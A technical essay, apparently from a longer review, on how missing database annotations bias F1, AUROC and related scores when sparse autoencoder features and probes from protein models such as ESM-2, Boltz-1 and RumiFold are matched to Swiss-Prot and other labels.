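Jiang, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *The impact of incomplete knowledge on the evaluation of protein function prediction*, derived a related formula for how F1 changes when a database gains new annotations. They assumed that recall *r* is the same on old and new annotations. With ρ as the number of new annotations divided by the number of old ones, the change is

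$$\Delta F1 = F1 \cdot \rho \cdot \frac{2r - F1}{2r + F1 \cdot \rho}$$

Its sign depends on 2*r* − *F1*, so F1 rises exactly when recall exceeds half of F1, which matches the condition above. The formula also gives the correct size of the increase in the first example, where ρ is 700/300, or 2.33, and F1 rises by 0.45, from 0.41 to 0.86.

Jiang and his co-authors considered it too optimistic to assume equal recall on old and new annotations, because a predictor has often learned from limited or biased knowledge and may do worse on the new ones. When they simulated 50 old and 50 new annotations and halved recall on the new ones, the effect on F1 became much smaller. The half-F1 condition explains this. If recall on the missing instances is half the measured recall, the measured F1 is too low only when measured recall exceeds F1, which means recall must exceed precision. Otherwise the measured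 F1 is correct or too high.

### When the easy instances have the labels

Suppose 100 of 1,000 items are true instances, 50 easy to recognise and 50 hard. The database labels only the easy ones. A predictor flags only those 50, and its outputs for the hard instances are no higher on average than for the 900 negatives.

| Metric | Measured | True |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Recall | 1.0 | 0.50 |
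| F1 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Lift | 20 | 10 |
| AUROC | 1.0 | 0.75 |

All the scores except precision are too high. Lift doubles because it equals recall divided by the share of items flagged, so any error in measured recall carries over to it.

According to *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018), most positive-unlabelled data have a selection bias, for example because the labelled instances were easier to obtain or more obviously positive. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, give the example of medical records. Doctors are less likely to diagnose a disease with few symptoms, and whether a patient sees a doctor depends partly on income and social position. A protein database could be biased in both ways, since a sequence rule finds typical examples of a domain more easily than unusual ones, and laboratories study some organisms far more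 than others.

The two biases need not have the same effect. If a protein lacks labels only because nobody has studied its organism, its helices may be as easy to detect as any others. Recall on the unlabelled instances would then be close to recall on the labelled ones, and F1 would still be a lower bound. F1 might not be a lower bound if the unlabelled instances are hard for both the curators and the predictor to identify.

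### Per-domain recall and artificial test sets

The half-F1 condition applies to ordinary F1, where precision and recall are counted on the same items, but not directly to the mixed metric with per-domain recall. For that metric, the reciprocal formula implies that the measured F1 is too low if completing the labels lowers 1/precision by more than it raises 1/recall.

By this test, the Boltz-1 helix score of 0.41 is a safe lower bound. If the measured per-domain recall was 0.74, recall over all helices would have to be below about 0.26 to cancel the gain in precision. Without the audit, the gain in precision would be unknown.

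The guarantee for precision is also limited to the items in the test set. *Evaluation of Protein-protein Interaction Predictors with Noisy Partially Labeled Data Sets* (Wang and Ganapathiraju, 2015) discusses programs that predict which pairs of proteins interact. Researchers often test them on equal numbers of known interacting pairs and random pairs, and treat the random pairs as negatives. A few of the random pairs do interact, which makes measured precision slightly too low. But only about one pair in 300 to 1,500 interacts, so using a test set that is half positive makes measured precision far too high.

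Suppose a program classifies 95% of interacting pairs and 95% of non-interacting pairs correctly. Its precision is 0.95 on the balanced test set, but 0.06 on all pairs if one pair in 300 interacts. The missing labels hardly matter here. The measured precision is far higher than the precision a laboratory would get from the program's predictions, so it is not a lower bound.

### Rankings can flip

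Missing labels can change which of two predictors has the higher F1, even when the labels are missing uniformly.

| Predictor | True precision | True recall | True F1 | Measured F1 at *c* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Broad | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.33 |

The broad predictor has the higher true F1 but the lower measured F1. Missing labels multiply both precisions by 0.3, and when precision is that low, F1 depends on it much more than on recall. The ranking of these two predictors reverses whenever completeness is below about 0.66.

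The two rows could also describe one probe at two thresholds. With 1,000 true instances, the strict threshold flags 579 items and the broad one flags 1,143. Of the 564 additional items, 250 are real instances, enough to raise the true F1. Only about 75 of those 250 are labeled, so the measured F1 falls. Choosing the threshold with the best measured F1, as Simon and Zou did, therefore tends to select one that is too strict to find all the instances.

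Uniformly missing labels do not change how predictors rank by AUROC. The linear relation between measured and true AUROC has the same slope for every predictor scored on the same data, so the predictor with the higher measured AUROC also has the higher true AUROC. Wang and colleagues prove this and recommend computing AUROC against unlabelled data to choose between models when no negatives are available. The ranking by area under the precision-recall curve also stays the same if all the items come from one data set. At each threshold, precision is multiplied by *c* and recall is unchanged, so the area is multiplied by *c*.

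Claesen and colleagues conclude instead that the order of two models by either area can depend on the assumed share of positives among unlabelled items. In their example, the AUROCs of two models are 72.5% and 73.2% if that share is zero, and 75.5% and 74.7% if it is 10%. At 10%, the linear relation gives 75.0% and 75.8%, which keeps the original order. That relation follows directly from the definition of AUROC, so uniformly missing labels alone cannot cause the reversal. Their more general warning that closed-world scoring can select the wrong model is correct for F1.

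AUROC loses this protection when the labels are biased. In the example with 50 easy and 50 hard instances, the predictor that recognised only the easy ones had a measured AUROC of 1.0 and a true AUROC of 0.75. A second predictor that ranked all 100 instances equally well, with a true AUROC of 0.90, would have a measured AUROC of 0.88 and appear worse.

### Training on the same sparse labels

When a probe learns from sparse labels, the missing ones change its predictions as well as its score. Elkan and Noto worked out what happens under uniformly missing labels. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability that an item with activations *x* is a true instance, and *g*(*x*) the probability that it has a label. An item has a label only if it is an instance and the database happens to include it, so

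$$g(x) = c \cdot f(x)$$

A classifier trained to separate labelled from unlabelled items estimates *g*. Ranking items by *g* gives the same order as ranking them by *f*, but the outputs differ because *g* can never exceed *c*. At a completeness of 0.3, an item that is certainly an instance should get an output of 0.3, so the usual threshold of 0.5 would flag nothing. The equivalent threshold is half of *c*, or 0.15.

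The same relation gives an estimate of *c*. If positives and negatives are clearly separable, *f* is close to 1 for every labelled instance, so the classifier's average output on held-out labelled instances is close to *c*. Elkan and Noto generated 500 positives and 1,000 negatives and labelled a fifth of the positives. From 20 labelled instances, they estimated *c* as 0.193, when the true value was 0.2. But if the two classes overlap, *f* is below 1 for some real instances and the estimate is too low.

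Probes often use balanced class weights, as the Boltz-1 probes did, which raise the outputs so that they can exceed *c*. At a threshold of 0.5, an ideal probe with balanced weights flags every item that is more likely than average to be an instance. This cutoff does not depend on *c*, so it is the same with sparse and complete labels, but it is usually too low for good precision.

A real probe may rank examples somewhat less accurately even in the uniform case. If *f* is a logistic function, which levels off at 1, then *g* levels off at *c*, so a logistic probe can fit it only approximately. In Elkan and Noto's example, the boundaries learned from sparse and complete labels differed visibly but agreed closely wherever there were many data points. Missing labels also leave fewer positive examples to learn from, which makes any probe less reliable.

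Biased labels cause a more serious problem. The constant *c* then becomes a function *e*(*x*), which Bekker and Davis call the propensity score: the probability that a true instance with activations *x* has a label. The classifier now learns

$$g(x) = e(x) \cdot f(x)$$

Suppose 90% of instances in well-studied proteins are labeled, but only 5% of those in obscure proteins are. A residue with a 60% chance of being an instance gets an output of 0.54 if it is in a well-studied protein, while a residue with a 95% chance gets 0.05 if it is in an obscure one. The probe ranks the weaker candidate far above the stronger one because it has partly learned which proteins attract research.

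Held-out data from the same database would not reveal this, because the test labels have the same bias as the training labels. A probe that predicts which instances curators annotate therefore scores better than one that detects the concept everywhere. It can exceed the ceiling for uniformly missing labels while becoming worse at detecting the concept.

Some labeling biases leave the ranking intact. If curators label the clearest instances most often, *e*(*x*) rises with *f*(*x*), and so does their product. Bekker and Davis describe this case, and *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that the order holds under a broad range of label errors that depend on the item. A probe trained on such data can rank items correctly and still have a score that overstates how many instances it finds, because the labeled instances are the easy ones.

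According to *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, correcting for other kinds of bias requires an estimate of the propensity score or a strong assumption about how the labels arose. For a protein database, the propensity score would be the probability that an instance attracted a curator's attention.

### Choosing the best of many features

The formulas also assume that nobody used the test labels to choose the predictor. Studies of SAE features usually break this assumption by reporting the best match among thousands of features. Even if every feature were unrelated to the concept, one would probably match a few labels by chance.

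Per-domain recall makes this worse for rare concepts. Suppose a concept has one labelled domain of 50 residues in a data set of 45,000 residues, and each of 2,048 features fires on one residue chosen at random. Each feature has about a 1 in 900 chance of firing inside the domain, and any that does has a precision, per-domain recall and F1 of 1. The chance that at least one feature gets this perfect score is about 90%. Real features fire on more residues than that, but the scorer can also choose among several thresholds for each feature.

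Jedryszek and colleagues saw this effect in their Boltz-1 results and call it the winner's curse. For some concepts, the best single SAE feature had a higher F1 than the probe, although the probe could use all the activations at once. Most of these were rare concepts for which the probe scored close to zero on held-out proteins. The researchers had chosen and scored the best features on the same data.

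To estimate how much of a score was due to chance, they shifted the labels along the sequence, which keeps the labels' number and grouping but breaks their connection to the activations. They then repeated the whole search for the best feature and subtracted the resulting F1 from the original. For the suspicious rare concepts, almost none of the F1 remained. Higher-scoring matches, such as disulfide bonds, passed the test.

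Missing labels lower a feature's score on average, while choosing the best of many features raises the chosen feature's score. Sparse labels strengthen both effects, the second because a concept with fewer labelled instances is easier to match by chance. The F1 of a best-matching feature can therefore be too high even if labels are missing uniformly. Scoring the chosen feature on new proteins removes the gain from selection, but the labels are still incomplete.

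## Protein language models: SAE features matched to Swiss-Prot

In their InterPLM study, Simon and Zou searched for matches on one set of proteins and counted only those that also held on another, to guard against matches that arose by chance. Later studies of protein models have largely followed their method. The InterPLM counts below come from the 2024 preprint, and the paper appeared in *Nature Methods* in 2025.

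### 433 concepts and two halves of 50,000 proteins

The two researchers sampled 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins and split them into halves of 25,000. They converted the annotations into a yes-or-no label for every residue and kept each concept that had more than 10 labelled domains or more than 1,500 labelled residues in the first half. That left 433 concepts, from disulfide bonds and active sites to whole domains. The filter removed rarely annotated concepts before the researchers scored any features.

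A feature matched a concept if its F1, with recall counted per domain, was above 0.5 in both halves. In the best layer of ESM-2, 2,548 of the 10,240 features matched at least one concept, and the features covered 143 concepts. When Simon and Zou scored the network's own neurons the same way, at most 46 neurons in a layer matched any concept, and they covered 15 concepts.

The gap between 2,548 features and 46 neurons is partly due to size, since the SAE has 10,240 features and the layer has only 320 neurons. These counts are 25% of the features and 14% of the neurons. The concept counts are easier to compare because both are out of 433, although the features have more chances to match a concept because there are more of them.

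A control with shuffled weights shows that extra chances to find a match don't produce matches on their own. Simon and Zou shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix of ESM-2, trained new SAEs on the shuffled model and repeated the search. Hundreds of the new features each responded to a single type of amino acid, but none matched a Swiss-Prot concept. The matches therefore depend on what ESM-2 learned in training.

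The control can't show how many labels are missing, because the real and scrambled networks are scored against the same labels. Missing labels could also distort the comparison with neurons, because they make F1 favour strict predictors over broad ones, and SAE features tend to be narrower than neurons. This could have widened the gap between 143 and 15, but probably didn't create it.

The two halves are also less independent than they look, because Swiss-Prot contains many versions of the same protein from different species and the procedure does not keep these relatives in the same half. A feature that responds to one protein family in the first half will usually respond to members of the same family in the second.

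### What the 0.5 cut-off does to a poorly annotated concept

A cut-off turns a gradual loss of score into a yes-or-no result. If labels are missing uniformly, a feature with true precision *p* and true recall *r* passes 0.5 only if the concept's completeness is high enough:

$$c > \frac{r}{p\,(4r - 1)}$$

This follows from the formula for measured F1, and it also holds for per-domain recall if whole domains lack labels at random.

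| True precision | True recall | True F1 | Completeness needed to pass 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

Active sites may be close to this limit. At most about 41% of the Swiss-Prot entries that describe a catalysed reaction have a labelled active site. If every enzyme with a described reaction has a site that curators would mark, a detector with a true precision of 0.9 and a true recall of 0.8 gets a measured F1 of 0.51. This is only 0.01 above the threshold, so a slightly worse detector would not be counted as one.

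Good features for well-annotated concepts qualify easily. But when a concept has too few labels, all the features that match it, often several, can drop out of the count together, and the model then seems to have no feature for that concept. The 290 concepts without a match in InterPLM are therefore a mixture of concepts that ESM-2 or the SAE doesn't represent well and concepts with too few labels, and the published scores don't separate them.

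### Three cases of apparent false positives

Simon and Zou looked at some activations on unlabelled proteins and argued that the database was at fault.

Feature f/939 fires on one conserved residue in the Nudix box, a short motif found in a family of enzymes. Every protein on which it fired strongly had the Swiss-Prot label except B2GFH1. In that protein, the sequence around the residue where the feature fired closely resembled the labelled motifs. The researchers then found that the protein's entry in InterPro, which combines several databases of protein families and domains, also refers to a Nudix motif.

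The second feature, f/436, fires across a span of about 80 residues in peptidase S1 domains, which belong to a large group of protein-cutting enzymes. It also fired on a protein with no peptidase S1 label, but InterPro again listed the domain.

In both cases, InterPro confirmed that the protein contains the motif or domain, but not that it lies at the residues where the feature fired. The resemblance to labelled examples makes a coincidence unlikely. InterPro annotations are also largely computational predictions, so their agreement with the feature is good evidence of a gap in Swiss-Prot but not experimental confirmation.

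In the third case, a feature numbered both f/9046 and f/9047 in the paper fires in bacterial glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. Most of the proteins it fires on have a written description of this activity but no labelled binding sites. One protein has labelled binding sites for a sugar-carrying molecule and a magnesium ion, next to the residues on which the feature fires. Simon and Zou used those positions to suggest binding sites in the other proteins, and said that the suggestions need further validation.

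Even if the suggestions are right, adding them to the labels might not improve the feature's score. If the feature fires beside the binding residues, its activations would still count as errors even with complete binding-site labels. The feature would then be useful for finding missing labels even though it doesn't detect the labelled residues themselves.

These examples show that some apparent false positives are correct, but not how often. Simon and Zou chose them from features with strong matches and did not report how many unlabelled activations they examined or how many checks failed. Even in a random sample, two confirmations out of two would be weak evidence, since a true rate of 22% would produce two confirmations about one time in twenty. Their later statement that "false positive" predictions "often" indicate missing annotations therefore goes beyond the evidence. The Boltz-1 audit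 could give a percentage because it looked up the apparent false positives as a group and compared the result with a base rate.

The selection also favours cases in which missing labels do little harm. B2GFH1 stood out because all the other strongly activated proteins had a label, so adding the missing one would barely change the feature's F1. When most true instances lack labels, no single exception stands out, and the missing labels lower the score much more. The glycosyltransferase feature is closer to that situation, and it is the only example without an outside check.

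An unlabelled activation can also mean that the feature is broader than the concept, as with two of Simon and Zou's beta-barrel features. InterPro can help distinguish this from a missing annotation, but only where it has an entry.

### From 8 million to 3 billion parameters

In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Parsan, Yang and Yang applied the same F1 method to the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2 and to the 8-million-parameter version that Simon and Zou had used. They trained two types of SAE on each: TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, and Matryoshka, which also forces smaller groups of features to reconstruct the activations on their own. Each SAE had 20,480 features.

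| Model | SAE | Concepts matched, out of 476 | Feature-concept pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | Matryoshka | 72 (15%) | 287 |
| 8 million | TopK | 95 (20%) | 844 |
| 3 billion | Matryoshka | 233 (49%) | 2,677 |
| 3 billion | TopK | 233 (49%) | 2,461 |

The larger model almost certainly represents more of these concepts in a form that an SAE can recover. All four rows use the same labels, so missing labels alone cannot explain why one model does so much better. The 3-billion-parameter model also had a higher F1 on more than 400 concepts, by 0.25 on average. This is stronger evidence than the number of concepts with an F1 above 0.5, because it does not depend on the choice of cut-off.

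The absolute figure of 49% is harder to interpret. With the TopK SAE, the larger model matched 76% of domain concepts but only 36% of regions and 14% of motifs. Domains account for 195 of its 233 matches. Many of Swiss-Prot's domain labels come from sequence rules that curators can apply to any protein, so they are probably more complete than labels that depend on experiments. This would make domains easier to match under a fixed cut-off.

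Completeness is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Zinc fingers are small domains with recognisable sequences, but only 5 of 15 zinc-finger concepts had a match. Large domains may also be easier to match because per-domain recall counts the whole domain as found if one residue anywhere inside it is correct.

### RumiFold: fewer labelled features, more concepts

*RumiFold* (November 2026) replaces the fixed cut-off with a comparison. Lu, Bau and Jin trained SAEs with 16,384 features on the internal values that their model uses to answer questions about a protein. They compared the features with 562 residue-level concepts and 8,714 protein-level ones, such as families and enzyme classes. A feature received a label only if it predicted the concept better than an untrained SAE of the same size did on proteins set aside for testing.

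This rule penalizes poorly annotated concepts less, because missing labels lower the scores of both the trained and untrained SAEs. A feature for a concept with a completeness of 0.2 can still qualify, even though it would almost never reach an F1 of 0.5.

By this rule, 13.7% of the active features had a label, compared with 1.1% in the untrained SAE. The share was higher, at 21.3%, in an SAE trained on ESM-C, the protein language model that supplies RumiFold's input. Taken alone, these shares make RumiFold's representation look less biological than its input.

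The number of concepts with a dedicated feature changed in the opposite direction:

| SAE trained on | Features with a label | Domains and motifs (of 179) | Binding sites (of 141) | Active sites (of 69) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-C input | 21.3% | 37 | 17 | 7 |
| RumiFold, before training on gene function | 13.6% | 50 | 32 | 13 |
| RumiFold, after training on gene function | 13.7% | 64 | 35 | 19 |

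Many of the ESM-C features detected protein families, and these raised the share without covering many more sites. RumiFold had fewer labelled features but covered nearly twice as many of these concepts, 118 against 61 for ESM-C. Coverage is more useful than the share to someone who wants to know which parts of biology a model represents.

Lu and his co-authors conclude that their label scores are lower bounds. This is probably right for the weaker matches, but less certain for their best example, a feature for the histidines that bind the molecule ubiquinone, which has an F1 of 0.96. If this is an ordinary F1, it is a lower bound only if the feature finds at least 48% of the unlabelled histidines that bind ubiquinone. A feature tuned to well-studied families could find fewer.

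### Geometric descriptors and statistical significance

One way to avoid the problem of missing annotations is to use descriptors that exist for every residue. In *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (August 2026), Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee described the backbone around each residue with 44 numbers. Most measure local shape, such as curvature, twist and contacts with other parts of the chain, and a few record the amino acids nearby. They took the coordinates from AlphaFold predictions.

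Their test runs in the opposite direction from InterPLM's. For each SAE feature, they trained a classifier on the 44 numbers to predict where the feature fires. They also tested whether the position of an InterPro annotation predicts where it fires. To judge significance, they shuffled the firing residues within each protein 100 times, checked whether the real arrangement was easier to predict than the shuffled ones, and corrected for testing thousands of features.

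Across the three reported layers, geometry predicted 84 to 94% of features better than chance, while residue-level InterPro annotations did so for 42 to 68%. The comparison does not support treating this difference as the share of features hidden by gaps in InterPro.

A significant result means only that the prediction beats shuffled data, which is a low standard when a feature fires on about 1% of residues. Suppose a feature fires on 100 of 10,000 residues, and a geometric rule flags 1,000 residues, including 50 of those 100. A random set of 1,000 residues would include about 10 of them, with a typical variation of 3, so the association is real and highly significant. But the rule predicts poorly where the feature fires, because the feature doesn't fire on 950 of the 1,000 flagged residues, and the rule misses half of the residues where it does.

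The team measured predictive strength separately with PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is about 0.01 for a random predictor here and 1 for a perfect one. On held-out proteins, most of the significant features scored below 0.3: 95% in layer 2, 82% in layer 4 and 92% in layer 6. Given the coverage in each layer, this means geometry predicts about 4%, 17% and 8% of all features in layers 2, 4 and 6 with a PR-AUC above 0.3. Setlur and colleagues also distinguish significance from strength, and focus on this smaller group.

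The geometric method also has more freedom, because it fits a flexible classifier to 44 inputs for each feature, while the database method chooses one existing annotation. A fairer test of missing labels would keep the concept and the method fixed and vary only how complete the labels are. The comparison of Swiss-Prot and DSSP helices nearly does this.

AlphaFold's structures are predictions, so the descriptors can contain errors that a protein language model also makes. The team acknowledges this possible circularity and checked a few cases against experimental structures.

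The geometric descriptors are most useful for refining existing labels. For instance, four features in layer 4 match the same InterPro domain but fire on different parts of it: one on the two ends of a helical region, one on its middle, one on the connections between helical regions and one on a later helical stretch. A feature's database label can therefore be correct but leave out most of what distinguishes the feature.

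### Testing written descriptions of Boltz-1 features

Jedryszek and Crook (August 2026) labelled features differently, by having a language model write a description of each feature and then testing it. They examined 141 SAE features from the middle of the Boltz-1 trunk. First, another instance of the language model had to pick the odd one out of five protein segments, four on which a feature fired and one on which a different feature fired. For 17 features it succeeded at least half the time, where guessing would succeed one time in five.

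The descriptions of those 17 features contained two kinds of claim. Some named the amino acid on which the feature fires, and others named that amino acid's surroundings, such as "histidine or cysteine that binds zinc". Before calculating any scores, the researchers matched each claim by hand to a category in Swiss-Prot or DSSP. They then measured fold enrichment, or lift, which stays the same on average if labels are missing uniformly.

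A claim held if the 95% confidence interval for its enrichment was entirely above 1. All 17 claims about amino acids held, with enrichments from 6 to 85, as expected, since the language model had been given the residues. Of the 16 testable claims about surroundings, 11 held.

These enrichments depend heavily on the choice of background. One feature fires on the histidine in His-Arg-Asp, a motif in the active site of many kinases. Its enrichment for this motif is 4,516 compared with all residues, but much of that comes simply from firing on histidines. Compared only with other histidines, it is 114. Jedryszek and Crook used the stricter background for every claim about a residue's surroundings, and one claim, about prolines at structural boundaries, failed as a result.

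Missing labels can still cause a correct claim to fail, because having fewer labelled hits widens the confidence interval. If 10 of a feature's 20 firing residues are real binding sites, a completeness of 0.3 leaves about three labelled hits, which may be too few to support the claim.

In this study, however, missing labels do not explain most of the failures. Three of the five failed claims concern the ends of helices or other structural boundaries, for which DSSP provides dense labels. Two of the five, including one about helix ends, rested on only four and seven firing residues in the claimed setting, so the researchers call them underpowered rather than refuted. The proline feature had a separate problem because it fires on 86.5% of all prolines, so its enrichment among prolines could not exceed 1.16. All the claims about zinc binding, other binding or active sites, and the kinase motif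 held.

The researchers also did not score claims that had no suitable category, such as those about membrane-spanning regions. Counting these claims as failures would have repeated the mistake of treating a missing label as a negative.

The test is not fully independent, because the language model was given nearby Swiss-Prot annotations when it wrote the descriptions. Removing the proteins in its input changed none of the verdicts. A stricter exclusion left two features with too little data to test their surroundings and a third below the required standard. Enrichment can also be too high if a feature fires mainly in well-annotated proteins, because the residues where it fires are then more likely to have labels of every kind.

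The figure of 11 in 16 applies only to features that passed the odd-one-out test. That test mostly favored features that fire on a consistent amino acid, and a simple rule using only amino-acid identity did slightly better on it than the language model. Features that respond to shape regardless of the amino acid would rarely have reached the second stage.

### Model, SAE or database

Simon and Zou used SAEs with 10,240 features to study the 8-million-parameter ESM-2, as did Setlur and colleagues. Comparing their results is a way to test whether the share of labelled features describes the model.

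| Labels and rule | Share of features that qualify |
|---|---|
| Swiss-Prot, F1 above 0.5 in both halves | 25% in the best layer |
| InterPro by residue, better than shuffled data | 42–68% |
| Geometry, better than shuffled data | 84–94% |
| Geometry, better than shuffled data and PR-AUC above 0.3 | 4–17% |

The two teams trained their SAEs separately, which may explain some of the variation. But the last two rows use the same SAEs and descriptors, and the share still falls from more than 84% to 17% or less under the stricter standard. A percentage of labelled features is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rule for counting a feature as labelled and the source of the labels.

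The type of SAE also affects the number of matches. In the study by Parsan, Yang and Yang, changing only the SAE on the 8-million-parameter model, to a TopK design, raised the number of feature-concept pairs from 287 to 844, a factor of 2.9. Keeping TopK and moving to a 3-billion-parameter model raised it to 2,461, also a factor of 2.9. The number of concepts matched rose by a factor of 1.3 with the change of SAE and 2.5 with the change of model. Counting concepts is therefore a better way to compare models, because the count depends less on how an SAE divides a concept among its features.

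Simon and Zou also used Swiss-Prot to choose their SAEs. They trained 20 for each layer and kept the one whose features best matched Swiss-Prot annotations in part of the first half of the proteins. This is reasonable for finding known biology, but it favours SAEs that divide activations according to the curators' categories.

Some kinds of feature are also more likely to have a database entry. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, Bai et al., 2025) found that ESM-2 has a mixture of generic and family-specific features. Databases name thousands of protein families, so a family-specific feature has a good chance of matching one. A generic feature, which activates on a pattern shared by unrelated proteins, might match no category even if the annotations for every existing category were complete.

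Simon and Zou's experiment with written descriptions suggests that many unlabelled features have a recognisable meaning. A language model described 1,200 features, then used the descriptions to predict how strongly each feature would fire on new proteins. Its predictions had a median correlation of 0.72 with the real values. The quality of a feature's match to Swiss-Prot barely correlated with how well its description worked (0.11). One of the successfully described features detects a repeating helical structure that has no Swiss-Prot annotation.

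This is fairly good evidence that the database limits the share of labelled features. It is weaker evidence about individual residues, because the predictions covered only the highest activation in each protein, and the language model had access to the protein's name and family. A description that identifies the right family can predict this maximum well without identifying what the feature responds to inside the protein.

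## Telling a missing label from a feature broader than the concept

An SAE feature that fires on many unlabelled items may be detecting the named concept in items where the database is missing the label. It may instead be detecting a broader concept that includes the named one, in which case the labels are right and the feature's name is too narrow. Recall is high and precision is low in both cases, and the two can produce identical counts.

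### One set of counts, two explanations

Suppose a database of 10,000 proteins labels 100 of them as members of a receptor family. A feature fires on 270 proteins, 90 with the label and 180 without.

| | If labels are missing | If the feature is broader |
|---|---|---|
| Receptors in the database | 300 | 100 |
| Receptors with a label | 100 | 100 |
| Related proteins that are not receptors | 0 | 200 |
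| True positives, false positives, false negatives, true negatives | 90, 180, 10, 9,720 | 90, 180, 10, 9,720 |
| Measured precision, recall, F1 | 0.33, 0.90, 0.49 | 0.33, 0.90, 0.49 |
| True precision, recall, F1 for receptors | 1.0, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.33, 0.90, 0.49 |

If labels are missing, all 180 unlabelled proteins are receptors and the database needs more labels. If the feature is broader than the concept, none of the 180 is a receptor, but all belong to the wider group. The feature would then score 0.95 for that group and would need a different name.

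A better metric can't distinguish the two columns, because every metric is calculated from the activations and the labels, which are the same in both. In a real case, the 180 could also be a mix of receptors, relatives and plain errors.

### Three features for beta barrels

A beta barrel is a sheet of strands curled into a closed tube. TonB-dependent receptors, which bacteria use to take in nutrients such as iron, are one of several protein families with this shape. Simon and Zou grouped InterPLM's features by how similar their directions were and found a cluster of three that all matched the Swiss-Prot label for the barrels of these receptors.

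One of the three features, f/1503, had an F1 of 0.998. The other two scored 0.793 and 0.611, with high recall but lower precision, and the proteins that activated them most strongly included other kinds of beta barrel. Because recall cannot exceed 1, these F1 scores imply precision of at least 0.66 and 0.44, so up to 34% and 56% of the residues they flagged had no receptor label. Flagged residues in other beta barrels are false positives if the concept is "TonB-dependent receptor" but correct if it is "beta barrel".

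The score of f/1503 is good evidence against missing labels as the explanation. If labels were missing uniformly, even a perfect detector could reach 0.998 only if about 99.6% of the receptors were labeled. More labels could be missing if f/1503 fails to detect the same receptors that the curators missed, for instance because both rely on the same sequence pattern. It seems more likely that two features respond to barrels in general.

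Both broader features pass InterPLM's cut-off of 0.5, so a count of matched features includes some whose matched label is too narrow.

The distinction is easier to see in photographs, because anyone can check an unlabelled item by looking at it. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched small groups of SAE features to attributes in a collection of bird photographs. For "orange upperparts", three of the four most strongly activating images lacked that label. Those birds were orange on the underside instead, so the labels were right and the features were broader than the concept. For "striped breast", the top images looked striped, and one was clearly mislabelled.

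One case in the same study fits neither explanation. The top four images for "sports ball" all showed tennis, but one had no visible ball. The feature seems to respond to settings where balls are common, rather than to a wider category of object.

### Removing and adding labels on purpose

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested how 18 metrics respond when a concept has too few or too many labels. They showed that 19 earlier studies had all compared a unit's activations with a record of which inputs contain the concept, though the studies differed in their choice of metric. A unit can be a neuron, an SAE feature or a probe's output.

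The team treats the concept as a prediction of when the unit fires, so their "recall" is the unit's precision as a predictor of the concept, and their "precision" is its recall. The figures below use the unit as the predictor.

Their motivating example is a neuron that fires on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Its recall is 1.0 for "pet", "dog" and "cat", and its precision is 1.0 for "pet" and "animal". Only "pet" has an F1 of 1.0, compared with 0.8 for "dog" and 0.67 for "animal".

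The two tests turn this example into a general procedure:

1. Take a unit and its correct concept, and calculate the score.
2. For the missing labels test, delete each positive label with a probability of one half. For the extra labels test, keep every positive label and add random ones until there are about twice as many.
3. Recalculate the score with the same activations.
4. Record whether the score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

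The researchers counted a metric as passing if its score fell for more than 90% of units in both tests. This had to hold for real units, averaged over eight settings, and for simulated units that match their concept perfectly. The table gives the results for real units.

| Metric | Score fell after removing labels | Score fell after adding labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | Pass |
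| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | Pass |
| Area under the precision-recall curve (concept as predictor) | 96% | 99% | Pass |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | Pass |
| Intersection over union | 94% | 100% | Pass |
| Recall | 46% | 100% | Fail |
| AUROC | 53% | 100% | Fail |
| Balanced accuracy | 64% | 100% | Fail |
| Difference in mean activation | 60% | 99% | Fail |
| Precision | 99% | 0% | Fail |
| Correlation, half the sample from top activations | 88% | 60% | Fail |
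| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | Fail |
| Rank correlation | 64% | 49% | Fail |

The other five metrics are variants. AUROC and balanced accuracy with the concept as predictor fail the extra labels test, as does rank correlation on the sample weighted towards top activations. The remaining two were borderline.

The 46% figure for recall is close to what chance would produce. Random deletion leaves recall unchanged on average, so recall falls slightly for about half the units and rises slightly for the others.

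Missing labels lower AUROC less when the concept is rarer, as its formula for uniformly missing labels predicts. For a simulated perfect unit, deleting half the labels lowered AUROC by 0.166 when half the inputs contained the concept, by 0.026 when 10% did, and by 0.0003 when 0.1% did.

### Results by setting

The averages hide some variation. This table shows how often each score fell in the missing labels test.

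| Units | Correlation | F1 | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classifier, output layer | 100% | 96% | 46% | 21% |
| ImageNet classifier, hidden layer | 100% | 100% | 47% | 47% |
| Places365 classifier, output layer | 99% | 57% | 48% | 42% |
| Places365 classifier, hidden layer | 100% | 100% | 45% | 50% |
| Bird attributes, network trained on them | 100% | 100% | 38% | 100% |
| Bird attributes, linear probes | 100% | 100% | 44% | 100% |
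| GPT-2 small, output layer | 97% | 99% | 47% | 34% |
| GPT-2 XL, output layer | 99% | 98% | 49% | 29% |

AUROC reacts reliably only for the bird attributes, each present in at least 5% of images, whereas a single ImageNet class covers 0.1%.

F1 passes on average but fails in the output layer of the Places365 classifier, which recognises types of scene. There it fell for only 57% of units, far short of the required 90%, probably because the activation threshold was very strict. If a unit flags 10 images, all correctly, and 100 images have the label, its F1 is 0.18. Deleting half the labels leaves about 5 true positives and 50 labels, which lowers F1 to 0.17. The expected fall is so small that chance can reverse it for an individual unit. F1 can therefore distinguish a concept from half of it only if the unit flags a large enough share of the concept's instances.

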